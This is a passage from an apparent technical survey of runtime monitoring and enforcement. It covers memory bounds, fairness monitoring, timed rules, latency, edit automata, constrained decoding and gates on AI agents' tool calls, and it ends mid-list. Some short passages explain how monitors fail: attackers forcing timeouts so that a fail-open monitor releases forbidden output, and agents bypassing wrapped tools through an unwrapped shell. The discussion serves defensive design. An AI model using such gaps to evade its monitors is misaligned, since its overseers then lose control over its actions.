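Cano and colleagues tested the monitor on power-consumption data from Google's data centres, varying the tolerance and the width of the range. The monitor frees a register as soon as the sum is clearly inside or outside the range. Most verdicts came while fewer than 60% of the registers allowed by the formula were active, and use never exceeded 80%. The researchers conclude that a monitor with 70% of the registers would still give a sound verdict most of the time.

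The same was true in a test with a neural network that classified handwritten digits in increasingly noisy images. As the accuracy fell, the monitor could report violations sooner and used fewer registers.

The saving is small in absolute terms. With the strictest tolerance in the power experiment, the formula allows for roughly 90 registers, which take less than a kilobyte. The saving would matter for a tiny device or a monitor that follows a great many streams. But a monitor with fewer registers can run out of them, most likely when the system is close to breaking the rule, because sums near the edge of the range occupy registers longest.

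### Estimating whether decisions are fair

Fairness between two groups of loan applicants depends on their approval rates. A monitor can estimate these rates with four counters, which track the number of applicants and approvals in each group. If a bank has seen 1,000 applicants from each group and approved 620 from group A and 580 from group B, the counters take 40 bits and the estimated difference is 4 percentage points.

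Chance alone could produce such a difference, so the monitor also needs a confidence interval. The method in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* matches each applicant from A with one from B. Each pair then contributes 1, 0 or −1 to the difference, and after t pairs the margin of error is

`√(σ² × ln(2/δ) / 2t)`

where σ is the width of the range of possible values, here 2, and δ is the accepted probability of error. With 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%, the margin is 8.6 points. The true difference therefore lies between −4.6 and 12.6 points with 95% confidence, and the bank may well be fair.

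To save memory, the monitor stores only the counts of results and draws a random order when it needs one for matching. This does no harm because the order of independent results carries no information. If 500 applicants from A arrive before the first from B, the monitor doesn't have to store all 500 results in order. Unmatched applicants still don't narrow the margin, which is 27 points with 1,000 applicants from A and only 100 from B.

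The calculation assumes that every applicant in a group has the same chance of approval, whatever happened before. But the decision may depend on facts the monitor cannot see. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, point out that the monitor will often belong to a third party with only a partial view of the system. Successive decisions may then depend on each other through the hidden facts, which would make the simple interval invalid.

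This solution also assumes that the system has run long enough to settle into a steady pattern, and that the monitor knows an upper limit on the *mixing time*, which is roughly how many steps the system takes to forget its starting point. A cautious limit makes the interval very wide. In one lending experiment in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, the limit was about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the estimate had nearly converged, but the interval still ran from −1 to 1, which excluded no possible value. For the difference in approval rates, narrowing the margin from 1 to 0.1 would take about a trillion observations.

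Computation time was much less of a problem. In the experiments, updates for the two fairness measures took 47 and 18 microseconds on average, although the slowest took 0.2 and 3.2 seconds. Such outliers would matter if each decision had to wait for the monitor.

### Why repeated looking needs wider intervals

The margin of 8.6 points is valid for a single check at a time chosen in advance. A live monitor checks after every decision, and each check is another chance of a misleading result. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* illustrates this with a fair coin. At any given moment, a standard interval contains the true value with a probability of at least 95%, but over an endless run it will at some point exclude the true value with probability 1. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever its interval excluded zero would eventually flag every fair bank as unfair.

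The remedy is an interval that has a 95% chance of being right at all moments together. A simple way to get one is to divide the permitted error of 5% among the moments, giving moment t a share of 6/(π²t²). These shares add up to 1, so the total error stays within 5%, but each single interval becomes wider. A more economical method divides time into stretches, each longer than the last by a constant factor, and gives a share to each stretch. There are far fewer stretches than moments, so each gets a larger share. The resulting margin is

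`(1/t) × √(1.064 σ²t × (2 ln(π ln(σ²t)/√6) + ln(2/δ)))`

The table compares the margins for the loan example, in percentage points.

| People per group | One moment, chosen in advance | All moments, a share for each moment | All moments, a share for each stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 19.0 | 18.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The better method makes hardly any difference at first but narrows the margin by a fifth after a million people per group. Even with this method, a monitor needs about 5,000 people per group to reach the 8.6-point margin that a single look gives after 1,000.

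All these intervals assume the approval rates stay the same. If the bank replaces its model, the old decisions remain in the counts and may hide a new bias for a long time. Discounting solves this problem, but the estimate then effectively depends on a limited number of recent decisions, so its margin never shrinks to zero. With r = s = 0.95, the formula in *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* gives a margin of about 15 points for the approval rate around a single moment, however long the monitor runs. With r = s = 0.99, the margin is about 7 points, but the estimate reacts more slowly to changes. Cano and colleagues prove that for signals with a continuous range of values, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor without further assumptions.

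The designer also has to choose what makes a decision "old". If the weights fall with every event, a group with few recent applicants has little influence on the estimate. If they fall only when someone from that group applies, both groups keep their influence, but the monitor may have to wait indefinitely for the next applicant. On Adult, a standard dataset for fairness research, the second version used many more registers.

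### Comparing individual decisions

A monitor needs only counts to check group fairness. *Individual fairness* requires that similar people receive similar decisions, and *robustness* requires that similar inputs lead to similar outputs. For example, a small change in the wording of a question should not reverse the answer. To check either rule, the monitor compares each new decision with earlier ones.

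By the counting argument, an exact monitor has to store every earlier applicant and decision, because the next applicant may resemble any of them. If two histories differ only in one applicant's decision, a similar applicant can arrive next, and the correct verdict then depends on which history occurred. If each applicant is described by 20 eight-byte numbers, a million applicants take up 160 MB, and comparing a new applicant with all of them takes 20 million subtractions. An index that groups similar applicants can avoid many of these comparisons, but the monitor still has to store the data.

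Checking only a window of recent events limits both memory and computation. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* gives the example of a monitor that checks the last ten events for unequal treatment, meaning two applicants from different groups who have the same credit score but get different decisions. The monitor never stores more than ten events, and it can estimate how often such cases occur by averaging the results. It misses any pair of applicants too far apart to fall within the same ten events.

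Rounding works for a whole run if there are few features. Suppose the bank uses three numbers for each applicant and the monitor divides each into ten bands, narrow enough that people in the same bands count as similar. For each of the 1,000 combinations, the monitor stores one bit for "someone was approved" and one for "someone was rejected", which takes 250 bytes in total. It raises an alarm when both bits are 1. Every alarm is correct, because two similar people have received different decisions. The monitor misses pairs who are similar but fall on opposite sides of a band boundary. With 20 features there would be 10²⁰ combinations, too many to give each its own bits. The monitor would have to store only the combinations that occur, and its memory would again grow with the number of applicants.

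## What does a deadline add to the problem?

The term "real-time monitoring" has two meanings. It can mean checking a rule that involves time, such as "the agent must log every deletion within 10 seconds", or it can mean giving a verdict within a certain time, for instance before a user sees the next piece of text. Either can occur without the other. An auditor's program can take all night to check the logging rule on last month's records. A live monitor for the bracket rule, which does not involve time, may have only a few milliseconds per token.

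### Rules with time limits

*Metric temporal logic* (MTL) extends LTL with time intervals. Every event carries a time-stamp, and each temporal operator can have an interval that limits how far away the other event may be. For example, "eventually[0,10] logged" holds at an event if a log entry appears at that event or at most 10 seconds later. The logging rule is then

`always (delete implies eventually[0,10] logged)`

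If the agent deletes a file at noon and the log entry arrives four seconds later, the monitor can clear the deletion then. If no entry arrives, the monitor must wait out the full 10 seconds before reporting a violation, because an entry at the last moment would still comply. Faster hardware cannot shorten this wait. Nested limits add up, so if a review must start within 5 seconds of a request and a decision must follow within 6 seconds of the review, a verdict may take 11 seconds.

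The monitor also needs a clock. If the agent hangs right after the deletion, no further event arrives, and a monitor that runs only when it receives an event will never report the missing log entry. The surrounding software can prevent this by sending the monitor a tick every second.

Like the limit of k events, a limit in seconds makes violations detectable. According to Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026), in *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, nobody had studied which timed rules are monitorable until 2025. They give a simple test for MTL formulas written with only "until", "and" and "not". A monitor can detect every violation if each "until" without a time limit lies inside an odd number of negations, and every satisfaction if each lies inside an even number. The logging rule becomes

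`not (true until (delete and not (true until[0,10] logged)))`

Only the outer "until" has no time limit, and it lies inside one negation, so a monitor can detect every violation. Without the 10-second limit, the inner "until", which lies inside two negations, would count too, and the formula would fail both tests. The result assumes that time keeps advancing. In a purely mathematical trace, infinitely many events could fit into the 10 seconds, and the limit would never expire.

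Bauer and colleagues face the same uncertainty about the future in a timed version of their three-valued logic. Some clocks in its automata record the time since the last event of some kind, and others predict the time until the next one. A live monitor cannot determine these predictions from the trace so far, so it has to store them and check them against later events.

If the wait is unacceptable, the rule's author can sometimes rewrite it to require the log entry before the action instead of after it. "No deletion unless the agent logged its intention in the previous 10 seconds" refers only to the past, so the monitor can give a verdict as soon as the deletion happens. But the monitor is then checking a statement of intent instead of a record of what happened.

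### Memory and the event rate

The monitor needs little memory to check the logging rule if it only has to raise an alarm. One log entry clears all earlier deletions, so the monitor can store just the time of the oldest unlogged one. It needs more memory if it has to give a separate verdict on every deletion. If a group of agents makes 1,000 deletions per second and no log entries arrive for 10 seconds, 10,000 deletions will be waiting for a verdict.

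Basin, Bhatt and Traytel, in *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, therefore proposed a stricter standard than trace-length independence. A monitor is *event-rate independent* if its memory does not depend on how many events occur in each unit of time. Some monitors for past-time rules already met this standard. *Almost Event-Rate Independent Monitoring*, a longer version by Basin, Bhatt and colleagues, explains why monitors for future-time rules did not. They gave a yes or no for each event in trace order, so they had to store information about every event still waiting for an answer.

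With the new method, the monitor can give an *equivalence verdict* as well as "true" or "false", which means that the answer for one event will be the same as the answer for an earlier one, although neither is settled yet.

1. For each unsettled deletion, the monitor stores what still has to happen. At first this is "eventually[0,10] logged".
2. If three seconds pass without a log entry, the condition becomes "eventually[0,7] logged".
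3. Two deletions with the same time-stamp always have the same condition. The monitor reports that their verdicts will be equal and drops the later one.
4. When a log entry arrives or the time runs out, the monitor gives a true-or-false verdict on the deletion it kept.

With time-stamps in whole seconds, the monitor stores at most 11 conditions instead of 10,000. Its memory use is only "almost" independent of the event rate because it has to identify each verdict's event by a time-stamp and a position within that second. The position takes 10 bits at 1,000 events per second and 20 bits at a million.

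Verdicts can arrive out of order, and a recipient who wants a yes or no for each deletion has to store the equivalences and resolve them later. Some of the memory use therefore moves from the monitor to the recipient. Basin and colleagues reply that users often want to know only whether a violation has occurred. Such users can ignore the equivalences, because the earliest violation always gets a plain "false".

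Finding equivalent conditions also takes time. For each event, the monitor solves several NP-complete problems, which no known algorithm can solve quickly in every case. The worst-case memory is doubly exponential in a measure of the formula's size that includes the length of its time limits. In practice, the conditions that arose were simple. Basin and colleagues tested their tool, Aerial, on streams with 100 to 100,000 events per time unit, and its memory use stayed constant even on the least favourable of four test formulas. With large random formulas at 100 events per time unit, Aerial needed 12 MB and MonPoly needed 100 MB. When they switched off the equivalence verdicts, Aerial often timed out above 1,000 events per time unit.

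Aerial handles only facts that carry no data. If each log entry must name the deleted object, two deletions in the same second can have different outcomes, so the monitor cannot merge them. Basin and colleagues left that extension to future work. Monitoring a single agent that calls a tool every few seconds hardly requires the method, since an ordinary queue would hold only a few entries.

### Average time and worst-case time

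A monitor can be fast on average and still miss a deadline. This can happen when it checks rules about the last n events. A common method splits this window of events in two. For each point in the older part where the window might begin, the monitor stores in advance the combined effect on the state machine of the events from there to the end of that part. For the newer part, it keeps one running result. When the oldest event drops out, the monitor moves to the next stored result, which takes one step.

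Eventually the older part is empty, and the monitor has to go through the whole window to prepare new results. If the window contains a million events and each step takes 10 nanoseconds, this one update takes 10 milliseconds, although the average update takes only tens of nanoseconds.

*Low-Latency Sliding Window Algorithms for Formal Languages* (Ganardi, Jachiet and colleagues, 2022) studies the worst-case time for a single update, called *latency*. Its algorithm starts a new split in the middle of the window as soon as the old one leaves the middle half, and spreads the preparation over many updates so that no single update takes long. The table gives the latency for several kinds of rule, leaving out constant factors.

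| Rule about the events in the window | Worst-case steps per update | For a million events |
|---|---|---|
| any regular language | constant | 1 |
| matching brackets of several types | constant | 1 |
| rules that a state machine with one counter can check | log n | 20 |
| one particular rule that needs a stack | at least about √n | 1,000 |

The last row depends on an unproven but widely used conjecture about multiplying matrices by vectors. A machine with a stack can check the same rule on a whole text with constant work per symbol, so the difficulty comes from the moving window.

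The results in the first three rows also hold for windows measured in time. But Ganardi and colleagues count each removal as a separate update. If a burst of 10,000 events expires at once, the monitor has to process 10,000 removals before it can judge the next event.

### Fixing time and memory in advance

Designers of aircraft monitors often have to know before take-off how much memory and time a monitor could need in the worst case. R2U2, which Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann designed for systems such as unmanned aircraft and small satellites, runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. When every time limit in a rule is finite, designers can calculate the memory and the longest wait for a verdict beforehand. For example, at 100 sensor readings per second, a 10-second limit covers 1,000 readings, so storing one true-or-false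 fact for each takes 1,000 bits.

R2U2 uses two monitors for each rule. One answers immediately at every clock tick, but its answer may be "maybe". The other replaces each "maybe" with a definite verdict at a later time known in advance. Reinbacher, Rozier and Schumann tried the system on flight data from Swift, an unmanned NASA aircraft. R2U2 reads sensor values as they pass through the aircraft's internal data connection, so it does not interfere with the certified flight software.

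For AI output, a circuit like this would speed up the state machine, which is already fast, but not a labeller that runs a neural network. A classifier that reads a fixed number of tokens and returns a score does the same amount of computation each time, so its running time is fairly predictable. A language model that writes its reasoning before it answers can take much longer on some inputs than others. On a shared server, either may also have to wait for other requests.

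### Keeping up with generated text

Suppose a model produces r tokens per second, the monitor collects them in chunks of c tokens, and each check takes g seconds. A new chunk is complete every c/r seconds. A monitor that checks one chunk at a time keeps up only if

`g ≤ c/r`

If the system holds each chunk of text until the monitor has checked it, the chunk's first token is delayed by about c/r + g seconds, where c is the number of tokens in the chunk, r is the number of tokens generated per second, and g is the time the check takes in seconds.

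With r = 50, c = 25 and g = 0.2, a chunk is complete every 0.5 seconds and the check takes 0.2 seconds, so the monitor keeps up. The first token of a chunk waits about 0.7 seconds and the last waits 0.2 seconds, so the user sees the beginning of a 500-token answer about 0.7 seconds late and the end 0.2 seconds late. The monitor is busy 40% of the time, so it could serve two such streams but not three.

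If the check takes 0.6 seconds instead, the monitor falls another 0.1 seconds behind with every chunk. After 100 chunks it is 10 seconds behind, and about 17 chunks are waiting in memory. A monitor that is too slow therefore also breaks its memory limit, unless the model pauses until the monitor catches up.

Smaller chunks reduce the wait only up to a point. If the check takes 0.2 seconds regardless of chunk size, chunks of fewer than 10 tokens arrive faster than the monitor can check them. At exactly 10 tokens, the first token waits 0.4 seconds, and the monitor has no time to spare. More machines can raise the number of chunks checked per second if each chunk can be checked without the previous one's result, but they do not shorten the wait for any single chunk.

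The check may also slow down as the answer grows. Suppose the monitor rereads the entire answer for each chunk, and the check takes 0.1 seconds plus 0.0004 seconds for each token so far. After 1,000 tokens, a check takes 0.5 seconds, and from then on the monitor falls behind. A monitor that keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text avoids this problem, if the summary is enough to check the rule.

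Averages can again be misleading. Suppose 19 of 20 checks take 0.2 seconds and one takes 1.5 seconds. The average is 0.265 seconds, well below the 0.5-second limit, but three more chunks arrive during the slow check. The monitor then catches up by 0.3 seconds per chunk, so the next four chunks have to wait to be checked.

### When a verdict is late

A designer can set a timeout and decide what happens when it expires. A *fail-open* system treats a missing verdict as permission, and a *fail-closed* system treats it as a violation. With a timeout of one second, the slow checks in the last example produce no verdict. An answer of 500 tokens has 20 chunks, so if slow checks occur independently, 64% of such answers will have at least one chunk without a verdict. A fail-open system would release these answers partly unchecked, and a fail-closed system would flag them even if nothing was wrong.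 If only one check in 1,000 is too slow, the share falls to 2%.

An attacker may be able to cause timeouts, for instance with text that takes unusually long to check. If the monitor fails open, letting output through when it times out, the attacker can get forbidden output past it. A monitor that fails closed blocks the output instead, so the attacker can only make the system unavailable. That is usually less harmful when the output could delete data.

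Skipping an event can also make later verdicts unreliable, because the monitor's state may no longer be correct. Under the stricter deletion rule, where a revocation cancels an approval, a missed approval leads to a false alarm and a missed revocation lets a forbidden deletion pass. To avoid wrong verdicts, a monitor can keep every state that is possible after the gap and give a verdict only when it would be the same in all of them. The next approval or revocation it sees shows whether the object is currently approved, but the monitor can never determine whether the agent made a forbidden deletion during the gap.

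### Estimating what happened in a gap

In *Runtime Verification with State Estimation* (2011), Stoller, Bartocci and colleagues replace the missing verdict with a probability. They use complete traces to learn a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical model in which the system moves between unseen states and each state produces certain events with certain probabilities. Their example is a Mars rover that receives commands, dispatches each one to an instrument and records whether it succeeded. In one model, the event after a dispatch has a 93% chance of being the instrument's report, and 97% of reports are successes. If the monitor sees a dispatch and then misses one event, there is a 0.93 × 0.97 ≈ 90% chance that the missed event was a success.

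The monitor stores one probability for every combination of a model state and a state of the rule's machine. When it sees an event, it updates these numbers with the event's probability in each state. During a gap, it adds up the effects of all events that could have occurred, weighted by their probabilities. In the experiment, the model had six states and the rule's machine had three, so the monitor needed 18 probabilities for each command it followed.

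Stoller and colleagues simulated 200 traces, used half of them to learn the model, and replaced 47% of the events with gaps. They then grouped the other traces by estimated probability and compared each group's estimate with the share of its traces that obeyed the rule. The average difference was about 2 percentage points, compared with 31 when the monitor ignored the gaps and checked only the visible events.

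The test favoured the method because the monitor received the exact length of every gap and the command each missing event belonged to. Even with accurate probabilities, if 100 runs each have a 90% chance of having obeyed the rule, about ten of them broke it, and the monitor cannot tell which ones. Stoller and colleagues argue that a rough model is good enough because it only has to fill gaps. That seems reasonable for a rover with a fixed routine, but less convincing for an AI agent under attack, which may behave quite differently from the traces used to learn the model.

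### Limiting the cost of monitoring

Some systems deliberately leave gaps in monitoring to limit the time it takes. In Huang, Seyster and colleagues' *Software Monitoring with Controllable Overhead*, the user sets a target overhead, such as 10%, so a program that normally takes 100 seconds should take about 110. A controller measures the actual overhead and switches the reporting of events off and on to stay near the target. Even with a target of zero, the remaining machinery adds 1% to 4% overhead.

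At a target overhead of 10%, the system typically found the range of values of a program's variables with an accuracy of 90% or better. Sampling suits this task because successive values of a variable are often close together, so one observation can be used to estimate the values around it. A monitor that misses a single unapproved deletion can't infer it from nearby events in this way. The simpler of the two controllers may also sample rare events too seldom, so Huang and colleagues designed the second to give each source of events its own share of the budget. Both controllers limit only the average overhead, so neither guarantees that a particular verdict will arrive on time.

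How the monitor chooses what to skip affects how many false alarms it raises. Suppose it can process half of all events and every permitted deletion has one earlier approval. If it picks events at random, it misses half of the approvals, so about half of the permitted deletions it sees look like violations. If it follows half of the sessions completely and ignores the rest, it finds about half of the violations and raises no false alarms. Stoller and colleagues describe a Java tool that works this way, checking some objects fully and others not at all.

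The monitor can also use its budget where a violation is most likely. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues use a probabilistic model to estimate which of many running monitors may soon detect a violation, and the overhead controller takes these estimates into account. Kalajdzic, Bartocci and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification with Particle Filtering*, estimate the system's state with a set of random samples called particles. The user can trade accuracy for speed by changing the number of particles or the frequency and length of the gaps in monitoring. During a gap, the monitor can still make partial observations with little overhead, which they call "peek events". An agent monitor could do something similar by reading only the names of tool calls when it has no time to analyse their arguments.

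## Can a monitor prevent a violation instead of reporting it?

A monitor can act on its verdict if it reaches it before the output takes effect. *Enforcement* means blocking, delaying or changing output so that a violation never takes effect. Which rules a monitor can enforce depends on whether it can only stop the system or can also hold events back, add events of its own, or limit which events the system can produce next.

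### Stopping the system

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors whose only response is to terminate a program that is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems belong to this group. Before each step, the monitor looks for a matching transition in its state machine. If it finds one, the program may take the step. Otherwise the monitor terminates the program.

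Schneider showed that monitors that can only stop the agent can enforce only safety properties. Consider the rule "every deletion is eventually logged", with no time limit. If the monitor permits a deletion, the agent may finish without logging it. If the monitor stops the agent to prevent this, it may cut short a trace that would have obeyed the rule by logging the deletion later. The monitor avoids this problem only when no later action can repair a violation, as is the case for a safety property.

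Ending a program never breaks a safety property, but it can still do harm. In one of Schneider's examples, a seller may do nothing except deliver once a customer has paid. The monitor can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver. Similarly, if a monitor stops an agent halfway through moving a set of files, the files are left split between two places.

A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties by stopping the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops. For example, if nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource, ending the program doesn't prevent the violation. Ending the program would prevent it if the rule counted program steps instead of seconds. The same problem arises with a rule that a log entry must follow each deletion within 10 seconds, since stopping the agent after a deletion keeps it from writing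 the entry. A monitor that could write the log entry itself would not have this problem.

### Holding events back

In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker describe *edit automata*, monitors that can suppress and insert events. To enforce a rule, the events such a monitor releases must always obey the rule, and the monitor must leave a trace unchanged if it already obeys the rule. The second requirement, *transparency*, excludes a monitor that blocks everything.

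An edit automaton can enforce the logging rule without a time limit. It holds back each deletion, and everything the agent does afterwards, until a log entry arrives.

| Agent's action | Monitor releases | Monitor still holds |
|---|---|---|
| read a report | read a report | nothing |
| delete A | nothing | delete A |
| delete B | nothing | delete A, delete B |
| log | delete A, delete B, log | nothing |
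| delete C | nothing | delete C |

If the agent stops at this point, file C survives and the released events obey the rule. No monitor could report a violation of this rule, because the log entry could always come later. A monitor can still enforce the rule by holding back the deletion until the agent logs it, which doesn't require knowing whether the agent ever will.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for every *renewal property*, provided that doing nothing obeys the property and a program can decide whether a finite trace obeys it. A renewal property is one that an endless trace obeys exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Renewal properties include every safety property, some liveness properties, and all rules about transactions. In a transaction, a sequence of actions may be invalid halfway but becomes valid once complete.

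The method fails if the agent always has something unfinished. Suppose each log entry covers only one deletion, and the agent deletes A, deletes B, logs A, deletes C, logs B and so on. Every deletion is eventually logged, but from the first deletion onward, at least one is always waiting for its log entry. The monitor would hold back the entire trace forever, although the trace satisfies the rule. If the monitor may reorder independent actions, it can avoid this by releasing "delete A" and "log A" together.

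To hold back an action, the monitor has to let the program continue as if the action had succeeded. It can do this by making the change in a copy of the data, much as a database keeps the changes of an unfinished transaction separate. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this is impossible for actions that depend on the outside world. For example, a monitor can't wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send it. Some actions also have a different effect if they are delayed, and the monitor may be unable to insert others, for instance because it lacks a secret key. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) includes such limits in the theory and constructs monitors that suppress only the actions they can suppress in reality.

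These limits matter for AI agents because a model usually needs the result of one tool call to choose the next. Text is easier to hold back because a model can finish a paragraph without hearing from the reader. The main drawback is the delay before the text is released.

### Memory for enforcement

*Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* constructs an edit automaton whose state is two sequences, the events it has released so far and the events it is holding back. If the rule has a finite state machine, the monitor can store that machine's current state instead of the released events. It can't summarise the held events in the same way, because transparency requires it to release them exactly as they were. If there are m kinds of event, k held events can form mᵏ sequences. By the counting argument from the section on memory, each sequence needs its own state, because the same log entry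 must make the monitor release a different sequence in each case. A real monitor also has to store the arguments of every held call, such as the full text of a changed file.

A fixed amount of memory is therefore enough only if a limited number of events can pass between one moment when the trace obeys the rule and the next. A program can check this in advance by searching the rule's state machine for a loop of unfinished states from which the agent could still satisfy the rule. The logging rule has such a loop, since the agent may delete any number of files before it logs. The stricter rule "the agent logs each deletion before it does anything else" has no such loop, and its monitor holds at most one event.

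When a fixed buffer is full, the safer way to make room is to drop held events that take the state machine round a loop, because the machine ends up in the same state without them. Dropping the oldest or newest event may leave a sequence that breaks the rule. If the machine has N states, any N consecutive events contain a loop, so a buffer of that size can always make room. In the table above, the monitor could drop "delete B". The released events would still obey the rule, but the monitor would no longer be transparent, and the agent would continue as if file B were gone. A monitor for an agent would probably do better to refuse further actions until the agent has logged the deletions.

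Monitors that only permit or refuse actions need no buffer, but they still have to store information about past events. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that store only the set of events they have permitted, not the order of the events or how many times each occurred. If the list of possible events is fixed, this takes one bit per possible event, however long the trace.

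Such a *shallow history* is enough for several rules that real organisations use. Under the Chinese Wall policy, for example, a consultant who has seen one company's data may not open the data of a competitor. Another policy classifies a program by what it has done so far:

- a browser may use the network, temporary files and the console;
- an editor may use the user's files, temporary files and the console;
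- a shell may use the console and start other programs.

The monitor permits a request only if it and all earlier requests fit within one of these classes, so a program that has read the user's files can no longer open a network connection. The monitor needs only five bits of memory to enforce this rule. The same rule would make it harder for an attacker to trick an AI agent into sending private files to an outside server.

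A shallow history, which records only the set of past events, is not enough when order matters. Fong proves this with a policy that allows four events in the orders abcd and badc. A monitor with a shallow history is in the same state after ab as after ba, so it also has to accept abdc and bacd. It cannot enforce the stricter deletion rule either, because "approve, revoke" and "revoke, approve" leave the same set, but only the second permits the deletion. Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi instead limited the size of the history and classified the rules that monitors with a bounded history can enforce.

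Schneider did not consider finite memory a practical limitation, because the security policies of real systems need little storage. That seems right for the rules in this list, but it is less certain for agents that handle an open-ended number of objects, or for monitors that have to hold back whole documents.

### Constrained decoding

A monitor can intervene before a language model produces its next token. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. Before this conversion, *constrained decoding* sets the score of every token that would break a given format to minus infinity. Those tokens then have zero probability and are never drawn, so the monitor doesn't have to withhold them.

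Suppose a JSON schema, which is a formal description of a JSON document, requires an object with a single field "ok" whose value is true or false. If the format allows no spaces, only `{"ok":true}` and `{"ok":false}` are valid. The model has written `{"ok":` so far, and the vocabulary contains these possible continuations:

| Token | Probability before masking | Allowed | Probability after masking |
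|---|---|---|---|
| `"yes"` | 40% | no | 0% |
| `true` | 30% | yes | 60% |
| `false` | 14% | yes | 28% |
| `null` | 10% | no | 0% |
| `true}` | 5% | yes | 10% |
| `t` | 1% | yes | 2% |

The allowed tokens had a total probability of 50%, so masking doubles each of them.

The schema describes characters, but the model writes tokens, which don't always begin and end where the parts of the schema do. The token `true}` contains both the value and the bracket that closes the object. The token `t` stops in the middle of a word, and after it the software may allow only tokens such as `r`, `rue` and `rue}`. To decide whether a token is allowed, the software has to check its characters against the grammar one by one, making sure that each can still lead to valid output. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens of about four characters each, this would take around half a million steps for every token the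 model writes.

For a format with a finite state machine, the software can do this work in advance and store one mask for each state. At one bit per token, a mask takes 16 KB. JSON with unlimited nesting has no finite state machine, but most tokens can still be checked without looking at every open bracket. After `{"items": [1, 2`, the token `]` is always allowed and `}` never is, whatever surrounds the list. A token like `]}` does depend on the outer brackets, because it is valid only if the list sits directly inside an object. *XGrammar* (Dong, 2024) describes a system that checks the tokens that don't depend on outer brackets in advance, and only the rest while the model is running. It also computes the masks while the graphics processor runs the model. At 50 tokens per second, a mask adds no delay if it is ready within 20 milliseconds.

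Dong reports speeds up to 100 times those of earlier systems, with almost no slowdown of the model as a whole. But XGrammar has to prepare the complete grammar before the model starts, which is a problem for agents. An agent may have hundreds of tools, each with its own format for arguments, and the set of tools can change with every request. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *XGrammar-2*, address this in three ways:

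- The model writes free text until it produces the opening words of a tool call. The software then switches to the grammar for that tool, and back to free text when the call is complete.
- Grammars that share a part, such as the format of a date, also share the masks for it.
- The software computes the most time-consuming masks while the model reads the prompt, and others only when the output reaches a state that needs them.

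Li and colleagues report that their system prepares a grammar for tool calls more than six times faster than earlier systems, and that the slowdown is again close to zero. Both results are the developers' own measurements.

The guarantee covers only what the grammar describes, and it holds only if the output is complete. Until every bracket is closed, the software can forbid the token that ends the reply, but a length limit may still cut the document off. To prevent this, a mask could forbid new brackets when the remaining space is only enough to close the open ones.

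Masking can also change the meaning of an answer. Suppose an unconstrained model would answer "unknown" in 60% of cases, "yes" in 30% and "unlikely" in 10%, and that "unknown" and "unlikely" both start with the token `un`. A schema allows only "yes" and "unlikely". The model picks `un` first in 70% of cases, which the mask permits because "unlikely" starts that way. The mask then leaves `likely` as the only next token, so the model answers "unlikely" in 70% of cases. If the software instead discarded invalid answers and asked again, the share would be 25%. Every masked answer has the right format, but most of the "unlikely" ones would have been "unknown" without the mask. Adding "unknown" to the schema solves the problem in this case. More generally, a designer can let the model reason in free text first and apply the grammar only to the final answer or tool call.

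A correctly formatted tool call can still delete the wrong database. To prevent that, the decoding mask would have to depend on earlier events, such as approvals. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, does this by combining temporal rules with constrained decoding.

### Shields for actions

The corresponding idea for actions is a *shield*. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes how Könighofer and colleagues generate shields from safety properties. These shields are state machines that replace one action with another. Researchers use shields with reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The shield either removes unsafe actions from the agent's choices or replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one.

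A shield often has to intervene well before the violation. If a robot needs two metres to stop, the shield must make it brake two metres from the wall, because at one metre every action leads to a collision. A mask can avoid dead ends in text because the grammar defines all valid continuations, but a robot's shield needs a model of how the robot and its surroundings move. The shield's guarantee depends on the accuracy of that model.

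### Attempts and effects

Nobody has a complete model of a tool-using agent's environment, and the practical choice is usually to allow or block each tool call. Ferrando's system AgenticRV makes that decision at the points where an agent's software passes a call to a tool. It works with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and with two protocols, MCP for connecting models to tools and A2A for communication between agents.

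A monitor that blocks actions must distinguish an attempt from its effect. If it blocks an unapproved deletion, the file still exists, but the three-state machine for the deletion rule stays in "breached" and rejects every later deletion, even after an approval. Ferrando describes this as stopping after a failure and notes that these rejections are not evidence that the later requests are unsafe.

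A gate that can recover instead checks whether the current request would break the rule if it were added to the effects that have actually occurred. It rejects the first deletion, records the approval when it arrives, and then permits the second attempt. A separate monitor can keep a permanent record of the rejected attempt for an audit. Resetting the machine after each rejection would work poorly, because it would also erase approvals and revocations that still matter.

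The gate also needs enough information to meet the first section's condition that any two prefixes that look the same to the monitor must have the same correct answer. Ferrando tested what happens when they don't, using a rule that a report about an incident needs approval for that same incident. The approvals came through LangGraph and the reports through MCP. A second monitor checked each report's text and destination throughout.

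| What the approval monitor received | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Safe reports blocked (of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| events from both, with the incident's identifier | 0 | 0 |
| events from both, without the identifier | 1 | 0 |
| events from MCP only | 0 | 2 |

Without the identifier, an approval for one incident also let through a report about another. Without the LangGraph events, the monitor received no approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. A gate can prevent violations by rejecting every request it cannot confirm is allowed, but it then also blocks some legitimate ones.

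### When blocking guarantees prevention

Ferrando proves that the completed effects always obey a safety rule if four conditions hold. Each can fail in ordinary ways.

1. Every effect passes through a point where the monitor can hold it. This fails if the agent can reach a database through a wrapped tool and also through a shell command that has no wrapper.
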